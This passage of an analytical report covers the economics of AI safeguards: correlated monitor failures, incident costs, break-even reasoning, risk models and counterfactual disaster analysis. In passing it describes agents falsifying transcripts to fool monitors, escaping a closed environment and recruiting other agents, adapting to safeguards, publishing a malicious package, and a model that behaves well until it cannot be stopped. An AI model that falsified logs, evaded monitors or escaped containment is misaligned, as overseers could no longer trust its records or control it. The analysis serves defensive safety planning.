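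### Safeguards that fail together

The monitor alone prevents 16 incidents and the prompts alone prevent 13, but together they prevent fewer than 29 because both act on cause A. The monitor prevents 40% of the incidents from cause A, and the prompts prevent 15%. By the overlap formula from child health, the two together prevent 1 − 0.60 × 0.85 = 49%, or 19.6 incidents. The prompts also prevent seven incidents from cause B, for a total of 26.6. If a company already has the monitor, adding the prompts prevents another 10.6 incidents, at $0.28 million per incident instead of $0.23 million.

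This assumes the two measures work independently. If the monitor would have caught every misread task that the prompts catch, the only additional incidents the prompts would prevent are the seven from cause B, at a cost of $0.43 million each.

Assuming that safeguards fail independently is often too optimistic, because they can share a weakness. Several monitors may read the same log, run on the same model or send their alarms to the same few people. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified entries in their transcripts, and a false entry could mislead every monitor that relied on it.

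Suppose that a monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions. If a second monitor is equally good and independent, the pair misses 1%, and a third reduces that to 0.1%. Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses are due to falsified logs that fool all of them:

missed by two monitors = 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² = 5.3%

The pair misses more than five times as many dangerous actions as the independence formula predicts. A third monitor would reduce the miss rate only to 5.0%, so the company would do better to spend on protecting the logs or on a safeguard that doesn't read them, such as removing the agents' ability to delete.

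The people who respond to warnings can also be a shared weakness. OpenAI's staff had three warnings before the break-in. If each had an independent 50% chance of leading to a lasting stop, the chance that at least one would was 87.5%. But if everyone who received them believed the agents' behaviour was harmless, three warnings were not much more likely to lead to a lasting stop than one.

Jackson (2026), of the policy research organisation RAND, is more pessimistic in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Jackson draws on Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which argues that failures in complex systems interact in ways nobody can foresee. When the parts are also tightly connected, with little slack, an error may spread before people have time to understand it. Perrow concluded that some accidents in such systems are inevitable, however good the safety devices are. Jackson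 expects "normal AI accidents" because companies are adding fast, unpredictable agents to already complex systems.

Air travel is also complex, yet the fatal accident rate of US airlines has fallen steeply. Safeguards could still greatly reduce the risk, even if Perrow is right that it cannot reach zero.

Jackson concludes that companies and governments should invest in resilience, the ability to withstand incidents and recover from them. A count of prevented incidents does not capture the benefit of such measures. In the invented company, the monitor, prompts and filter together prevent 31.1 incidents and leave 68.9. Backups that cut the loss from each remaining incident by 30% would save another $20.7 million, more than any of the three measures saves alone.

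### One very expensive incident

The ranking changes if one incident is much worse than the others. If one of the 25 incidents from cause C had cost $100 million and the other 24 still cost $1 million each, the average loss from cause C would be $4.96 million. The filter's benefit would then rise from $4.5 million to about $22 million, the largest of the three.

Most of that $22 million comes from an 18% chance of preventing a single $100 million incident (90% efficacy at 20% coverage). In the other 82% of cases, the filter prevents only small incidents, which saves about $4.3 million. A company that bought the filter and suffered the $100 million loss anyway might wrongly conclude that it had wasted its money.

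One year of records is also too little to estimate how often such a loss occurs. If it happens once in five years, the filter's average benefit is about $8 million a year. That is less than the monitor's $16 million or the prompts' $13 million, although the filter would still save the most per dollar spent. An attacker who can do $100 million of damage may also be better than most at getting past a filter. If the filter's efficacy against that attacker is 30% instead of 90%, its benefit in the bad year falls from $22 million to about $10 million.

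### What an incident costs

Few companies could say whether their incidents cost $1 million each. Alfi and Cone write in *Mapping the unknown* (2026) that nobody knows the total cost of AI incidents because nobody tracks them consistently. US companies have to discuss AI risks in their public filings, but they tend to use generic language that gives little idea of how frequent or severe incidents are.

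Alfi and Cone describe a draft framework that the consultancy Oxford Economics produced with the technology company HCLTech for US financial firms. It classifies incidents by type, such as a faulty risk assessment or a badly executed trade, and records the causes, the direct and indirect costs, the kind of AI involved and the part of the business that used it. Intervention modelling requires both causes and costs, which this framework keeps in the same record. Oxford Economics has not yet tested it with people who work in the industry.

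A company's own accounts would still leave out much of the harm. Allan Brooks's three weeks of delusion cost OpenAI almost nothing at the time, and the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published ended up on other organisations' systems. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on measures that mainly protect other people, which is one argument for legal liability or regulation.

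Some losses are so large and rare that there are no past costs to examine. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers have a financial reason to think carefully about who would suffer losses and who would have to pay. However, the estimated cost of a disaster has to be multiplied by its probability before it can be compared with the cost of prevention.

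### What would have to be true

Efficacy is usually uncertain as well. If the monitor stops 25% of incidents from cause A instead of 50%, it prevents eight, and its cost per prevented incident doubles to $0.5 million. The three measures' original costs per prevented incident differ by only about 12%, and few efficacy figures are that accurate. Even for Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's test on 52 actions is consistent with a catch rate from about 70% to 91%. Ranking the three measures by cost per prevented incident would therefore be little better than guessing.

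Deciding whether to buy the monitor at all is easier. The monitor costs $4 million, so it pays for itself if it prevents four incidents, which requires an efficacy of only 12.5%. People who disagree about whether its efficacy is 25% or 50% can still agree to buy it.

Jackson and his RAND colleague David Frelinger used this kind of reasoning in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025). RAND says the study presents a cost-benefit logic for "considering what must be true" for measures against AI risks, including prevention, mitigation and response, to justify their costs. The subtitle names industrial accidents, "9/11s" and extinction events among the possible disasters.

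According to Jackson, the study modelled its scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. The largest would matter to a whole country but would be far less severe than a national or global catastrophe. Jackson adds in the 2026 paper that enough incidents of this size could cancel much of AI's benefit, or even outweigh it.

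For a single possible disaster, the break-even condition is:

break-even probability = cost of the measure / (loss × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and halves the chance of a $1 billion loss. The measure pays for itself if the loss would otherwise have at least a 2% chance of happening each year. For a $100 million loss the threshold is 20%, and for a $100 billion loss it is 0.02%.

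This approach works best for losses of moderate size, because almost any measure looks worth its cost when the possible loss is enormous. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* applies similar reasoning to the largest losses. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, the United States could justify spending about 5% of its output every year to avoid it. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so a programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth $10,000 per person. The calculation supports spending much more on safety in general, but it uses no incident data, and without efficacy figures it can't show which measures to buy.

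A company can also pay to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose the monitor's efficacy is equally likely to be 25% or 75%, so it would prevent either eight or 24 incidents. With a $4 million budget and no further information, the company should buy the prompts and filter, which prevent 17.5. A perfect test would let it buy the monitor instead if the efficacy is 75%. The company would then prevent an average of (24 + 17.5) / 2 = 20.75 incidents, so the test is worth up to $3.25 million. But if the company can afford all three measures, the test has no value for this decision, because the monitor pays for itself at either efficacy.

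### Putting efficacy into risk models

The invented company could count its incidents, but when events have happened rarely or never, a modeller has to estimate their frequency from its parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for building such estimates and applies them to AI-assisted cyberattacks. The method divides the risk into scenarios. For each one, the modeller estimates how often the sequence of events begins, how likely it is to continue to the end, and how much harm would follow.

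Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 groups a year try to use an AI model to break into companies. Of these, 30% get useful help, 10% of those break in, and half of the intruders stay undetected long enough to do $20 million of damage:

200 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 3 damaging attacks a year, or $60 million

This calculation can include efficacy and coverage. A safeguard that blocks 60% of requests for such help, on half of the models attackers use, reduces the share who get help from 30% to 21%. That leaves 2.1 attacks and saves $18 million. If half of the blocked groups then get the same help from a model without the safeguard, the saving is only $9 million. A test on past attacks would miss this switch to another model, because it would show only that the safeguard blocked the request.

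*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists several uses for risk models. They can estimate the probability that harm will exceed a set limit within a set time, which regulators could compare with the highest probability they would accept. They can also show which uncertain inputs matter most, and therefore which safeguards most need testing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that a number is easier to prove wrong than a word like "significantly", so modellers can learn more from their mistakes.

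The numbers can also look more certain than they are. If each of the three probabilities in the example is double what it should be, the estimated loss is eight times too high. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) accepts that precise numbers are not always feasible or appropriate, partly because the science of measuring AI is under-developed. It points to the British government's National Risk Register, which places very different threats on a common grid of likelihood and impact. Such a grid is good enough for deciding which dangers need attention, but probably too coarse for choosing between two safeguards against the same danger.

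Many of the inputs still come from experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Their ratings could help modellers choose which scenarios to work on first, but do not show which measures would help.

Surveys about safety measures are hard to use because experts can agree that a measure works while expecting it to prevent only one incident in a hundred. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, which surveyed 76 experts, the highest-rated measure was incident reporting and sharing security information. Between 70% and 91% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that it would be effective. But incident reporting would score zero in the invented company, because it can prevent only later incidents.

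*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 US experts, who were less hopeful, expressing limited optimism about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The two surveys covered different measures and people, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Neither survey provides a number that could replace the 60% in the cyberattack example.

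### Past incidents and future catastrophes

A company that spent its whole safety budget on preventing last year's incidents might do nothing about a disaster unlike any of them. How serious that mistake would be depends largely on whether catastrophes have the same causes as smaller incidents.

Some of the causes are probably the same. At Hugging Face, agents found a way out of a supposedly closed environment and recruited other agents, while staff treated the warnings as harmless. A far worse event could easily have all of these features. Other industries study near misses for this reason. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, draws on its author's experience in oil refining and chemicals. It lists investigating incidents and near misses among the ordinary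 tools of reliability engineering, alongside estimating the probability of failure.

*Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) offers insurers a way to learn more from past events. For each event, the analyst asks which changes would have pushed it towards disaster and how likely each change was. The result is a table of possible losses with a probability for each.

In January 2013, terrorists attacked a gas plant at In Amenas, Algeria, planning to blow it up. A stray bullet caused a power cut, which automatically shut the plant down and prevented the explosion. Insurers recorded a hostage crisis instead of a major industrial disaster. In December 1994, hijackers planned to fly an airliner into the Eiffel Tower, but an informant revealed the plan to French intelligence and commandos stormed the plane. Woo estimates at least a 10% chance that the informant would have failed. He argues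 that a successful attack would have led airlines to change their rules on hijackings years before September 2001.

The same could be done for the malicious package that 15 outside systems installed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an event like this has a 90% chance of causing a $1 million loss, a 9% chance of causing $20 million and a 1% chance of causing $1 billion:

expected loss = 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $12.7 million

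A measure that would have prevented the event deserves credit for $12.7 million, even if the recorded loss was only $1 million. This also makes the filter's estimated benefit depend less on whether a $100 million loss occurred that year, because the analyst can use Woo's method to estimate how close each ordinary incident came to a loss of that size.

Most of the $12.7 million comes from the 1% figure. If the true chance of a $1 billion loss is 0.1%, the expected loss is about $3.7 million. Woo does not show how he reached 10% for the informant, and nobody can rerun the hijacking to check, but investigators can sometimes rerun an AI incident. When Anthropic replayed its research model's break-ins from the point where the model had stopped on its own, the model usually carried on. Replays like these can measure how easily things could have gone worse, which was Woo's question, though this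 result covers only that model in that situation.

Woo also claims that very few disasters should surprise an analyst, because almost all had happened before in some form or easily could have. His examples make this look more convincing than it is, because he chose most of them knowing what came later. Woo notes that the cruise ship Costa Concordia had often passed very close to the shore before it sank in 2012, costing insurers more than $2 billion. An insurer in 2011 would have had to pick out that habit from all the other risky shipping practices that never led to a disaster.

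Critics of extrapolating from past incidents can also argue that a clean record is weak evidence against rare events. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen incidents was a catastrophe, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about 30 catastrophes a year if there were 10,000 incidents a year. Some catastrophes might also happen without similar, smaller incidents beforehand. If a model behaved well until it was too powerful for anyone to stop, its earlier record would contain no incidents.

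AI systems also change much faster than the records about them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes a lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of technological change, and notes that most risk management standards for AI predate today's general-purpose systems. Unlike gas pipes or storms, agents can adapt to a safeguard, as OpenAI's agents did after the company rebuilt its server. Efficacy estimates based on careless agents may therefore be much too high for agents that are trying to get around the safeguard.

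The most practical objection is that a budget based on past incidents gives nothing to dangers that have not yet caused one. A measure against a new cause, D, would have prevented none of the invented company's 100 incidents, so it would come last in every ranking. Yet a measure that costs $1 million a year and halves the annual chance of a $10 billion loss is worth buying if the chance without it is above one in 5,000.

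Forecasters can model an intervention without any incident data. Suppose a company delays training its next model by six weeks to improve its safety. Forecasters could estimate how long this would postpone dangerous capabilities, and the answer might be only a few days if the company's other research continues and its rivals do not wait. The estimate would depend on their model of AI progress, and they could not check the estimate against past incidents. It would also cover only timing, and the delay could be worth far more than those few days if the company used the six weeks to make its next model much safer.

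Past incidents are a better guide to whether safeguards work than to how often catastrophes will happen. They can show whether staff act on alarms, whether a closed environment stays closed and whether agents can fool a monitor, which would all matter in a much larger event. Estimates of how often catastrophes will happen have to come from scenarios, experiments and forecasts. A company could therefore rank its measures against recurring incidents by cost and severity. It could keep a separate budget for dangers with no record and use break-even probabilities to decide what to buy with it. Some measures would qualify for both budgets. For example, cutting a test environment off from the internet would have prevented several of the incidents of 2026 and would also limit what a more dangerous model could do.
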